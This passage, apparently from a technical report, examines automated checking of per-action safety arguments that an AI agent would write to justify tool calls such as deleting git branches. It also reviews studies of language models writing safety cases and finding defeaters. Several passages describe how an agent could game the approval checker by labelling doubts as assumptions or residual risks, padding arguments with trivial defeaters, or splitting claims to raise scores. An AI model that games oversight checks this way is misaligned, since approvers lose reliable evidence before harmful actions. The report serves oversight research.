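| Target of an ordinary defeater | Unsupported, unless the defeater is false, in which case the program ignores the defeater |
| Target of an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's verdict, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

Under these rules, a false subclaim makes its parent unsupported, not false. Suppose one of the 14 branches contains unmerged work, so C2 is false. The agent has argued that C1, C2 and C3 together are enough to make the deletion acceptable, not that all three are necessary. The user may want an abandoned branch gone even if nobody merged it. Concluding that C0 is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which infers "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A". The approver holds the call in either case, but the agent should give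 up on the deletion if C0 is false, whereas if C0 is only unsupported, it can leave out the unmerged branch and try again.

By design, an ordinary defeater makes the claim it targets unsupported, whether the doubt is true or merely unanswered, and however good the evidence for the claim. A note reading "I think there is something wrong here" is enough, because the program does not interpret the doubt and relies on a person having judged it relevant. This is a sensible default for engineers, who can dismiss a silly objection at the next meeting. In an automatic approval system, however, a reviewing model could halt the agent by attaching an irrelevant doubt to every tool call, so somebody would have to decide who may raise doubts and how quickly they expire.

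Even a true defeater leaves its target unsupported rather than false, because a doubt may not exactly negate the claim. To have the target marked false, an author has to use an exact defeater, whose claim is the negation of its target. ASCE cannot tell whether one English sentence negates another, so the author declares it by selecting an option, and the software then ignores any support beneath the target. D1, the doubt that the user meant local branches only, is an ordinary defeater. If somebody confirmed it, C1 would be unsupported under these rules, although anyone reading the two sentences would see that C1 was false.

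Assumptions need more care when an agent writes the argument, and so do "residual risks", which are defeaters that the author accepts and the program then treats as false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses the claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day, and lets an author accept an unanswered doubt about it as a residual risk. Human assessors are supposed to review each such decision. But an agent that could label "the user meant remote branches" an assumption, or D1 a residual risk, could get the verdict it wanted with no evidence. A checker for agents should probably reserve both labels for people, or for templates that people have approved.

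### The rules as a logic program

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby also translate their rules into logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". Here is a simplified version of the branch argument, which omits the side claim and goes straight from each item of evidence to its meaning:

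```
c0 :- c1, c2, c3.
c1 :- request_in_record, -d1.
c2 :- merge_list_present.
c3 :- activity_record_present.

request_in_record.
merge_list_present.
activity_record_present.
```

The last three lines are facts. The line for `c1` means "the user asked for this if the request is in the record and D1 is false". The minus sign stands for strict negation, which holds only when the program can prove that D1 is false. Many logic programming languages also have a weak negation, usually written `not`, which holds whenever the program fails to prove a statement. With `not d1` in place of `-d1`, a doubt that nobody had investigated would not block `c1`, because the program would have no proof of D1. An approval system could easily contain this mistake and appear to work in every test where the doubts had been resolved.

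A claim is unsupported when the program can prove neither the claim nor its strict negation. Answer set programming, a style of logic programming, can represent this because it has both kinds of negation. The Clarissa team used an answer set system called s(CASP), which starts from a question and works backwards to the facts that settle it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how ASCE exports the top claim as two questions. The first is whether the claim follows from the argument. If it does, s(CASP) returns the chain of reasons. If it does not, the user runs the second, negated question and gets an explanation of the failure, including any unresolved defeaters. If the explanation named D1, an agent would know that it needed to ask the user which branches to delete, which it could not learn from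 a bare refusal.

### The branch deletion, checked three times

The verdicts below come from applying the rules by hand to the same tool call in three situations. In all three, the evidence for C2 and C3 is present and unchallenged.

| Situation | D1 | C1 | C0 | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody raises D1 and nobody answers it | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Held |
| The user's explicit confirmation refutes D1 | False | True | True | Runs |
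| Nobody raises D1 | Absent | True | True | Runs, wrongly |

While D1 is on file and unanswered, it blocks C1, and C0 cannot be true without C1. More evidence that the branches are merged or idle would not remove the block, so the agent has to answer D1, the doubt about what the user meant.

Suppose the agent asks, and the user replies, "Yes, delete all 14 from the shared server." The agent can use this reply to answer D1 in two ways. It can file the reply beneath D1 as counter-evidence, meaning evidence that contradicts the claim above it. This makes D1 false, and it adds to the logic program the rule `-d1 :- reply_in_record` and the fact that the reply exists. Or the agent can target D1 with an exact defeater, "it is not the case that the user meant local branches only", and support that defeater with the reply. Adding the reply beneath C1 as further support would not help, because an unanswered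 defeater overrides whatever supports its target.

Attaching the reply to D1 as an ordinary second defeater would not work, because an ordinary defeater can only make its target unsupported. D1 would go from one kind of unsupported to another and would still block C1. The opening pages of *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* describe a second-level defeater as refuting the first without requiring the second-level defeater to be exact. A checker written from that description would give different results from one written from the rules.

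If nobody raises D1, the rule for `c1` has no defeater term. The request is in the record, so C1 is true, C0 follows, and the agent deletes branches that the user may have wanted to keep. The program has applied every rule correctly, but "true" here means only that each listed claim has support and each listed doubt has an answer. A program would also have accepted the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, because fuel seeping in from the refuelling valve was never listed as a hazard. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby explicitly leave the systematic search for defeaters to other work, and for an AI agent this search is likely to be the harder part of the problem.

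### How much a piece of evidence is worth

One of the rules might have caught the missing doubt. A claim about what the evidence means should count as true only if the evidence strongly favours it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, therefore separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". In the branch example, the measured claim is that the session record contains the words "clean up old branches", and the useful claim is that the user asked for this deletion. Nobody had considered whether those words strongly favour C1.

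Measurements can be correct and still not support the useful claim drawn from them. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, so it counted the bullet holes in those that came back. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines only 1.11, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the count covered only planes that had survived. Planes with badly damaged engines had mostly not returned, so the engines needed the armour more.

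To judge how strongly evidence supports a useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend what they call confirmation measures. One, which they credit to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds on the claim. A score near zero means the evidence barely distinguishes the claim from its opposite, and a strongly negative score means the evidence counts against the claim.

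An example with invented numbers shows how much more the explicit confirmation supports C1 than a vague request does. A user who wanted the remote branches deleted might type something as vague as "clean up old branches" with probability 0.5, and a user who did not want that might type it with probability 0.4. The ratio is 1.25, or 0.32 bits, which would raise the probability of C1 from 50% to only 56%. The explicit confirmation might have probability 0.9 if the user wants the deletion and 0.001 if not. That ratio is 900, or 9.8 bits, which would raise the probability from 50% to 99.9%.

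The probability of the claim alone would be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Suppose the agent usually guesses users' wishes correctly, so C1 has a probability of 95% before anyone looks at the request, and the vague message raises it to 96%. An approver who saw only the 96% might conclude that the message was good evidence, although it added only one percentage point.

With these numbers, an approver who weighed the request would have found C1 unsupported even though nobody had raised D1. But to estimate how often users type those words when they do not want remote branches deleted, the agent has to imagine such a user, which is nearly the same as thinking of D1. An agent that had not thought of D1 might put the probability at 0.01 instead of 0.4, and the same vague message would then score 5.6 bits. Good's measure is useful mainly because it makes the author consider the opposite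 claim. Bloomfield and Rushby seem to agree, since they accept applying the idea without numbers.

The rules also don't specify how many bits count as "strongly". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that the weight of evidence needed presumably depends on the use, such as how critical the system is for safety. A company could require fewer bits for deleting a local file than for making a payment.

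### What a program can check and what it leaves to people

The rules test whether an argument is valid, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as a matter of structure. Before anyone raises a defeater, an argument is valid if all its parts connect, it has one top claim, and every line of support ends in evidence or an assumption. The program does not interpret the sentences. If the agent replaced the record of the user's request with a weather forecast, the program would still evaluate C1 as true because evidence would be present.

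An argument is sound only if its steps and evidence are right, and in Assurance 2.0 people make that judgement. ASCE gives reviewers no way to mark a step as approved. It assumes that every step is sound until somebody attaches a defeater. This works well enough when several qualified people have read the argument, because the absence of defeaters is then some evidence that the steps are sound. The assumption is dangerous when an agent has just written the argument and nobody has read it. A safer checker would treat each step as unsupported until a reviewer, or a test on the content, had passed it.

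Murugesan and colleagues try to automate some of the tests on content. Their worked example is a safety case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. Safety case writers record each claim, such as "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", as separate labels for an object, a property and an environment. Experts then write rules about the labels, and s(CASP) searches the argument for violations. Consistency rules list properties that one object cannot have together, such as having no vulnerabilities and having residual security risks. Adequacy rules list what a claim requires. A claim that testing conforms to DO-178C, for example, requires evidence that the tests cover the requirements, passed, and exercised enough of the code. Completeness rules require every object of some type to have a property, and one such rule revealed that the drone's security assessment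 was not marked as finished.

Rules like these could catch the wrong deletion. A company might require that any argument for deleting remote branches include a message in which the user mentions remote branches. Without such a message, the argument would fail even if the agent never thought of D1. Somebody would still have to foresee the problem, but only once. A completeness rule could similarly reject the argument unless it included a merge record for each of the 14 branches.

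The labels still have to be right, because a wrong one could hide or create a contradiction. Entering them by hand is tedious, so the team added a language model that extracts them from the text, though they describe its support as limited. They report good feedback from people who write and evaluate safety cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but they don't report how many errors the rules found or missed.

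It is unclear how much of this can be bought. In May 2024, according to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, ASCE could not yet reason about refutation, so it could not assess a claim as false. By September, Bloomfield and Rushby were describing an add-on that evaluated arguments with defeaters by the rules above. Adelard now advertises a version of its CAE notation that follows Assurance 2.0, along with automatic checks of an argument's structure, but its product description mentions neither refutation nor s(CASP). Writing a new checker for agents would be fairly easy, because the basic rules fit in a short table, but deciding what counts as good evidence for each type of action would take far longer.

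### Which mistakes formal checking can find

Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher now at NASA, doubts that formal checking removes the mistakes that matter. In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), he reviewed twenty papers that proposed putting safety arguments, or something similar, into a formal language. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusions, but none had substantial evidence for this.

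He distinguishes formal fallacies from informal ones. A formal fallacy is a flaw in the pattern of an argument, which remains visible if you replace all the words with meaningless symbols. He takes a list of eight from a textbook:

- begging the question, where the conclusion is also a premise
- premises that cannot all be true
- a premise that contradicts the conclusion
- denying the antecedent
- affirming the consequent, or inferring A from "if A then B" and B
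- false conversion, such as inferring that all Bs are As because all As are Bs
- an undistributed middle term, as in "all cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs"
- illicit distribution of an end term, where the conclusion covers all of a group and the premises covered only some of it

A program can find all of these formal fallacies, but one that handles only symbols will miss an informal fallacy, which depends on what the words mean. Graydon gives an example in Prolog, a logic programming language. Banks are adjacent to rivers, and the Desert Bank is a bank, so Prolog concludes that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The inference is valid in form, and each premise is true in some sense of "bank", but the two premises use different senses. An agent that used one symbol for both meanings of "old" in the branch request would get the same kind of result.

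According to Graydon, formal checking does not detect the kinds of fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found in real safety cases. Once reasons are written as symbols, a program cannot distinguish an irrelevant one from a relevant one. People also need to review the formal part of the argument, even if a program has checked it. For example, a premise might give a program's running time, measured on the assumption that nothing interrupts it. The figure may be correct under those conditions, but only a person who sees how the argument uses it will notice that the program is constantly interrupted in service.

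Graydon also worries that fewer people can read formal logic than can read English. That objection is weaker for per-action arguments, because an agent can write both versions and a program can read the formal one. His main objection still applies. Agents may make more formal mistakes than engineers do, in which case the checks would catch more, but his review has no evidence on this. The checks take very little computation, so they are worth running anyway, as long as nobody takes a pass to mean that the argument is good.

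Some of the proposals in his review are more modest and perhaps more useful. Matsuno and Taguchi would give each blank in a template a type, so an author could not enter "Railway hazards" where the template requires the name of a system. A template for branch deletion could likewise reject a local branch where a remote one is required. A system by Tolchinsky and colleagues comes closest to a per-action argument. It helps people decide whether a proposed action is safe, such as transplanting a particular organ into a particular patient. Users add considerations for and against the action, and the software evaluates the resulting argument.

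Research on detecting fallacies automatically has not moved far beyond the limits Graydon described. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that existing tools mostly check structure, such as whether claims lead to evidence, and give little help with content. Most work using formal logic looks for logical fallacies. Yuan and Kelly instead paired common patterns of reasoning with questions for reviewers to ask. For an argument from ignorance, an obvious question would be how thoroughly anyone looked for evidence. A program could require an answer without interpreting it. Newer tools use language models to look for a wider range of doubts, but they have limited coverage and depend on human oversight.

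### Arguing by removing doubts

Some engineers would put doubts at the centre of the argument. In eliminative argumentation, which Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed from an idea that Francis Bacon published in 1620, an author starts from the claim that a system is unsafe, lists the ways this could be true, and tries to rule out each one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful application of the method to the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

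In Assurance 2.0, the author attaches an exact defeater to the top claim. For the branches, the defeater would be "deleting these 14 branches is not acceptable". The author would then list beneath it the reasons that might make it true: the user did not ask for the deletion, a branch contains unmerged work, or a colleague still needs one. Any one of these would be enough, so the author joins them with "or", where a positive argument would use "and". If the agent refutes them all, and no other reason exists, the defeater is false and C0 is true.

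Starting from the negative claim should reduce confirmation bias, because the agent has to look for reasons against the action before it can write anything. But the list of reasons must still be complete, and an agent that overlooked local branches when arguing for the deletion could also overlook them when listing objections.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score for such arguments, called Baconian probability, which Goodenough and colleagues proposed. If an author has listed n doubts and resolved i of them, the score is i|n, read as "i out of n". Confidence should increase with each doubt the author resolves, but the method does not define by how much. The score is not an ordinary probability, so 9|10 does not mean a 90% chance that the claim is true.

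The score is useful for tracking progress but is a poor reason to approve an action. With D1 raised and unanswered, the branch argument scores 0|1, and after the user's confirmation it scores 1|1. If the agent also raised and answered nine trivial doubts, such as whether the server's clock was right, the argument would score 10|10 without the action being any safer. If D1 were the only one of those ten left unanswered, the score would be 9|10, which looks good even though D1 is the only doubt that matters. Gohar and colleagues mention such "confidence-inflating" defeaters as a known problem in safety cases, and an agent that needed approval would have an incentive to produce them. If nobody raises any doubts, the score is 0|0, so the approver can at least see that nobody has looked for any.

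### Putting a number on confidence

An argument that barely passes gets the same verdict of true as one with overwhelming support. Many researchers have therefore tried to calculate a degree of confidence in the top claim from people's confidence in the evidence. At NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested 12 such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which compute the probability of a claim from the probabilities of whatever it depends on. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which score belief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages.

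They took each technique's published example, reproduced the calculation where they could, and altered the example so that any sensible person could say roughly what should happen to the answer. For nine of the 12 techniques, they found an alteration that gave an implausible result. The papers on the other three had no worked example to reproduce or usefully vary. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all 12 techniques had failed, which overstates the finding.

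In six of the techniques, good evidence could hide bad or missing evidence. One test used an argument covering 21 hazards, which scored 0.801 for how well the evidence supported the top claim. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence about one hazard so that it counted heavily against the claim that engineers had eliminated that hazard. The score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. The branch deletion could go wrong in the same way if records for 13 merged branches outweighed one record showing unmerged work. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, C0 cannot be true if even one subclaim fails.

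Three techniques were sensitive to how the author divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway combined 19 of the hazards in the same argument into one, the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence about it were unchanged. An agent that could choose how to divide its claims could use this to raise its own score.

The most worrying result for per-action arguments concerns a Bayesian technique by Zhao and colleagues. In their example, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated two hazards, and one input is the analyst's confidence that there are no others. When Graydon and Holloway set this input to 99.9%, the calculated confidence in safety was 90.0%. When they set it to 0.1%, meaning the analyst is almost certain that a hazard was missed, the result was still 86.4%. The calculation was therefore nearly insensitive to the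 kind of omission that led to the wrong deletion.

These are extreme cases, chosen to break the techniques, so they do not show how often an ordinary user would be misled. But only two of the techniques had any empirical evidence in their favour, and there was very little of it. One team had compared its formulas with the judgements of 31 master's students, but tested the formulas partly on the data it had used to set them. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate.

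Bloomfield and Rushby think that such methods fail because they try to check the logic and measure confidence at once. They instead check the logic first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. In 2024, they offered two simple formulas for the second step. One multiplies together the confidences in the subclaims, and the other adds up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. For an argument resting on 100 items with 99% confidence in each, the first gives 37% confidence and the second gives zero. Deleting part of the argument also raises the result of both formulas, since fewer items mean less doubt, although the logical check should then detect the gap.

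In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either formula for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on the argument's content. Their new method bases the calculation on why a claim has several subclaims. If testing and code analysis look for the same faults in different ways, for example, having both can raise confidence in the parent claim. If each subclaim covers a different circumstance, the method uses another formula. They argue that the method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but they still treat the number as a supplement to the logical verdict and to the search for defeaters.

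Other researchers continue to propose new ways to calculate confidence. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for describing confidence, with software that checks 12 rules for handling defeaters before it computes anything. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents confidence in each part of an argument as a combination of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and passes all three up the argument. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour. This is a greater concern if an agent supplies the inputs and benefits from a high score.

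Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests that would give reason to trust such numbers. Different analysts should get similar results from the same argument, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should score about the same, and systems with lower scores should have more accidents. The third test is hardly practical for aircraft or nuclear plants, but a developer could have an agent argue that several thousand simulated actions are safe, run them all, and check whether the actions with low-scoring arguments caused harm more often.

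## How well language models write arguments and find objections

A checker can only evaluate the claims and doubts it is given. For a single tool call, a language model would usually have to supply them by writing the argument and thinking of doubts such as D1, that the user meant local branches only. A second model might then review the result. Researchers have tested language models on all three tasks since 2023, but with safety arguments for whole systems, such as cars and infusion pumps, and mostly with models that are now old.

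### Filling in a template

The easiest way to get a well-formed argument from a model is to give it a template whose structure people have already fixed. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo turn GSN templates into complete arguments for particular systems. The researchers first translated each template into logical statements about its elements and their connections, so that the models would receive every template in the same form. The models could produce arguments that followed the templates, but they had trouble with some of the relationships that only templates contain, and they did less well than human experts. The researchers recommend that people and models share the work for now.

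A template can mark an element as repeated for each item on a list, as optional, or as a choice between alternatives. A template for deleting branches might require one claim per branch, stating that the branch is merged. If a command deleted 14 branches, a model that misread the template could write a single claim about all of them, which would make an unmerged branch harder to notice. A program could catch the mistake by comparing the number of claims with the number of branches in the command.

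Much of this work does not need a language model. Older tools copy the details from an engineering model of the system or from a table that engineers maintain. Odu and colleagues point out that the first method works only for systems designed with such models, and that a table can leave out important evidence if it isn't kept up to date. Neither seems a serious problem for the branch deletion, because the server already has the branch names and merge records. A program could copy these, and the language model would handle only the parts that need judgement, such as what the user's message means.

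*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same group later built its method into an online tool, SmartGSN, and applied it to cars. The automotive study includes a safety case for the part of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system, that predicts the paths of other road users. In the version that Yu and colleagues used, the case has 38 elements joined by 41 links, nearly five times the size of the branch argument. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) summarises one of the group's 2025 papers as finding the models' output "relatively good" but not good enough to certify a critical system without human intervention.

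### Finding objections

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to find defeaters in two safety arguments, in what they believe was the first test of its kind. They gave the model one claim at a time, told it to act as an expert safety analyst, and provided no other information about the system. The first argument, about the Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system, which prevents damage from unstable particle beams, had 61 claims and 103 defeaters already on file. The second had six claims about whether a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission, and a team member who knew the subject had independently listed 20 defeaters for it.

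Two researchers compared the model's answers with these lists. For each argument, the model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters and partly identified more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123. It also suggested five plausible doubts about the drone that were not on the list, including that birds might attack it and force it to dodge, which apparently happens quite often.

These are good results for a model that is now several generations old, but they measure only how many known doubts it found. Gohar and Lutz mention that GPT-3.5 also produced redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as doubts about budget constraints, but they don't report what share of its output was useless. An engineer can ignore far-fetched suggestions, but under the Assurance 2.0 rules an agent that tended to raise them would often stop itself from acting.

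The missed defeaters are more worrying, because many of them challenged an assumption behind the claim. One claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The engineers had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency might give a false reading, but GPT-3.5 missed this objection. D1 also challenges an assumption, because the agent takes the request to include remote branches even though the request never mentions them.

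Research on GPT-4 Turbo began with *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, in which Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) gave the model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, the method of listing doubts, called defeaters, and ruling them out. Two researchers marked the answers from 1 for totally correct to 5 for incorrect, and the average was 1.40. The model did best on the structure of the notation (1.125) and worst on the meaning of its elements (1.78). A typical question asked it to name the types of defeater, and others asked for a sample claim with a defeater against it. Knowing the method could be enough to do well on these questions, so the scores don't show whether the model can find flaws in a real argument.

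### Which objections are any good?

In a more demanding test in 2024, Viger and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 172 defeaters for parts of two industrial arguments, 97 for the collider and 75 for an adaptive cruise control system. Each defeater had to state what was wrong, where in the argument it was, and why it mattered. Two reviewers, with help from experts on the systems, scored each of these three elements 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

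Rohlinger and colleagues analysed the marks. For the "why" part, one reviewer gave the top mark to 120 of the 172 defeaters and the other to 119, or about 70% each. This looks like agreement, but the reviewers gave the same mark in only 103 cases, or 60%. Two people who each gave out top marks at random to 70% of the defeaters, and a 1 to the rest, would agree about 58% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

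Researchers usually correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the "why" part, kappa was −0.02 on the cruise control defeaters and 0.15 on the collider ones. The highest value for any part was 0.44.

The reviewers agreed on how many of GPT-4's reasons were good, but hardly at all on which ones. Nearly all of the disagreement was about whether a reason was specific or generic, so it is less serious than it sounds. Only four of the 344 marks for "why" were zeros. An approver may still find a generic reason to doubt a deletion worth raising with the user. But the results give a developer little help in deciding which of a model's objections should block an action.

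Rohlinger and colleagues then tried to automate the marking. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to convert each defeater into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained simple classifiers on defeaters that the reviewers had marked alike and tested them mostly on disputed ones. They report an average F1 of 0.84, where F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

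That score greatly overstates how well the classifier agrees with the reviewers. It seems to count a mark as right if it matches either reviewer, so when one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, any mark except 0 is accepted. The same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately. It gave the top mark 92% of the time on "what" and "why", whereas the two reviewers did so 55% and 68% of the time. One of the simpler classifiers scored 0.88 for "why" on the cruise control data, but its detailed figures are exactly those of a rule that gives every defeater the top mark. A checker that used such a classifier to filter objections would let nearly all of them through.

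### Reviewing a finished argument

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of GSN arguments. Each model reviewed four cases written by people, including cases for Baidu Apollo, an infusion pump and an instant-messaging server. They converted the diagrams to structured text and took four review criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its form is correct, whether it explains enough, and whether there are reasons it might fail. They used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

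Nobody had a list of the real faults in these cases, so the study could not measure how many the models found. Instead, one researcher read the reviews and scored them from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for being informative, coherent and useful. These are the average scores for usefulness when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example:

| Model | Following the argument | Form | Enough explanation | Reasons it might fail |
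|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

Three of the four models were most useful for reviewing an argument's form, which an ordinary program can check perfectly. All four sometimes overlooked goals with nothing beneath them. The infusion pump case had two different goals labelled G3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. A sensible design would give these checks to a program and use the model only to look for reasons the argument might fail, a task on which the models' reviews were moderately useful.

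Some of the scores were poor because the models could not see the documents that the cases referred to, so they flagged valid references as problems. An approver that could open each item of evidence would avoid this mistake.

The models also graded the arguments. Their average grades were all middling, between 2.5 and 3.75 on the same kind of scale, but they did not agree on which arguments deserved the better grades. A version of kappa for several raters was between −0.16 and 0.15. If an approver relied on such a grade, the decision would depend largely on which model the company had chosen.

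### Problems with a known answer

Part of the difficulty in these studies is that there is no correct answer to compare with. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing defeasible reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion, on problems that a program can solve exactly. Each problem is a small artificial theory with premises, rules, conflicts and preferences. Arguments in the theory can attack one another, and the preferences determine which attacks succeed. The 1,440 problems cover 12 tasks, such as working out which claims survive, explaining why a claim fails, and changing the theory so that a claim succeeds. A problem counts as solved only if the answer is completely correct.

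The researchers tested 18 models, but none from Anthropic and none of OpenAI's proprietary ones. The table shows some of the 18, each at its best setting.

| Model | All problems | Simplest third | Most complex third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
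| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.5% | 48.5% | 23.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash is a reason not to draw firm conclusions from studies of older models. But even Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 57.5% of the problems that asked why a claim fails. Its answers to these problems averaged 93.6 out of 100 when Deveci and colleagues gave partial credit. However, a mostly right answer is not much use in a safety argument, because one wrong claim can change the verdict.

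A checker would compute the verdicts for an agent, but the agent would still need to work out what to do about any open doubts. ArgGYM includes tasks of that kind. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding correct answers, and its score on fresh problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The score rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks where the model had to change a theory to get a required result, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that mostly involved analysing a given theory. An agent that developers reward for getting its actions approved might similarly become good at building arguments that pass without becoming much better at judging whether they should.

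ArgGYM's theories are mostly symbols, so success on them may not carry over to ordinary language. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets of everyday argument, including debates, essays and online discussions. The tasks cover argument skills in general, and only some involve objections. GPT-4.1 did best of 11 models, with an overall score of 0.633 out of 1 when the prompt included examples. It scored 0.560 on reasoning tasks, such as spotting fallacies, and 0.477 on judging the quality of an argument. Asking it to think step by step lowered the reasoning score to 0.465.

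Its score for generating arguments was 0.865, but that only measures how similar the text is to a human answer, and even the weakest model got 0.789. Ajjour and colleagues also had people rate counterarguments from four smaller models. The best, Mistral-22b, averaged 3.5 out of 5 for how well it countered the original argument when it had been trained on that task, and 2.8 when it had been trained only on other tasks. All of these models are now old, and people also disagree about argument quality, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge an argument for a tool call. They do suggest that a model's ability to write a fluent argument is a poor indicator of its ability to judge one.

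### The objections from NASA

The most thorough criticism of this research is *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), from NASA's Langley Research Center. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Seven proposed using models to write arguments, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of arguments into a formal language; some proposed more than one use. Only eight described any study of whether the idea worked.

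Four works tested a model's knowledge of notation. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals, and that knowing how to draw a claim about an aircraft is different from knowing about the aircraft. Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. The human versions came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating them. The human versions were also small academic examples that lacked much of what aviation standards require, and nobody had shown that they were worth copying. Some researchers complained that a model produced the wrong number of defeaters, but no one knows the right number. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

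Graydon and Lehman also argue that many published "defeaters" are failures of the system, such as a loss of power, which engineers should already have found through hazard analysis. They find it unclear whether looking for defeaters adds to that analysis or merely repeats it. They describe language models as producing "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning text produced without regard for the truth. When they searched Google for safety cases for PES, presumably programmable electronic systems, its AI summary gave advice on masks and gloves. They expect models to struggle with unusual cases and to repeat the mistakes in their training data.

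People would therefore have to check the output, and nobody knows how well they would do it. Checking an argument is a different task from writing one, and a plausible draft may tempt a busy engineer to think less. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that models would save much money, because most of the cost is in the thinking and a model saves only the typing. If models do contain useful patterns of argument and doubt, it might be better to give engineers those patterns as checklists. Graydon and Lehman list 14 questions for future research, including whether engineers would still notice evidence against their claims and ask for more evidence when they needed it.

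Newer results weaken the claim that models merely copy patterns. ArgGYM's problems come from a generator, so a model can hardly have memorised them, and the best scores are hard to explain as repeated text. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation for GPT-3.5's results on the drone battery argument, which Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written. These findings do not show that a model's statements about a particular system are true. Establishing that depends on how the approver checks the statements against records.

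The objection about small examples still applies to system-level safety cases. The five cases that Yu and colleagues used had between 24 and 76 elements, but they mention that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 documents. The objection has less force for per-action arguments, which are small by design. The problem for those is that Odu, Gohar, Viger, Yu and their colleagues all worked with arguments about whole systems, and none of them had an agent argue for its own next action. An agent has access to live records that the models in these studies lacked, but it also has an interest in the answer.

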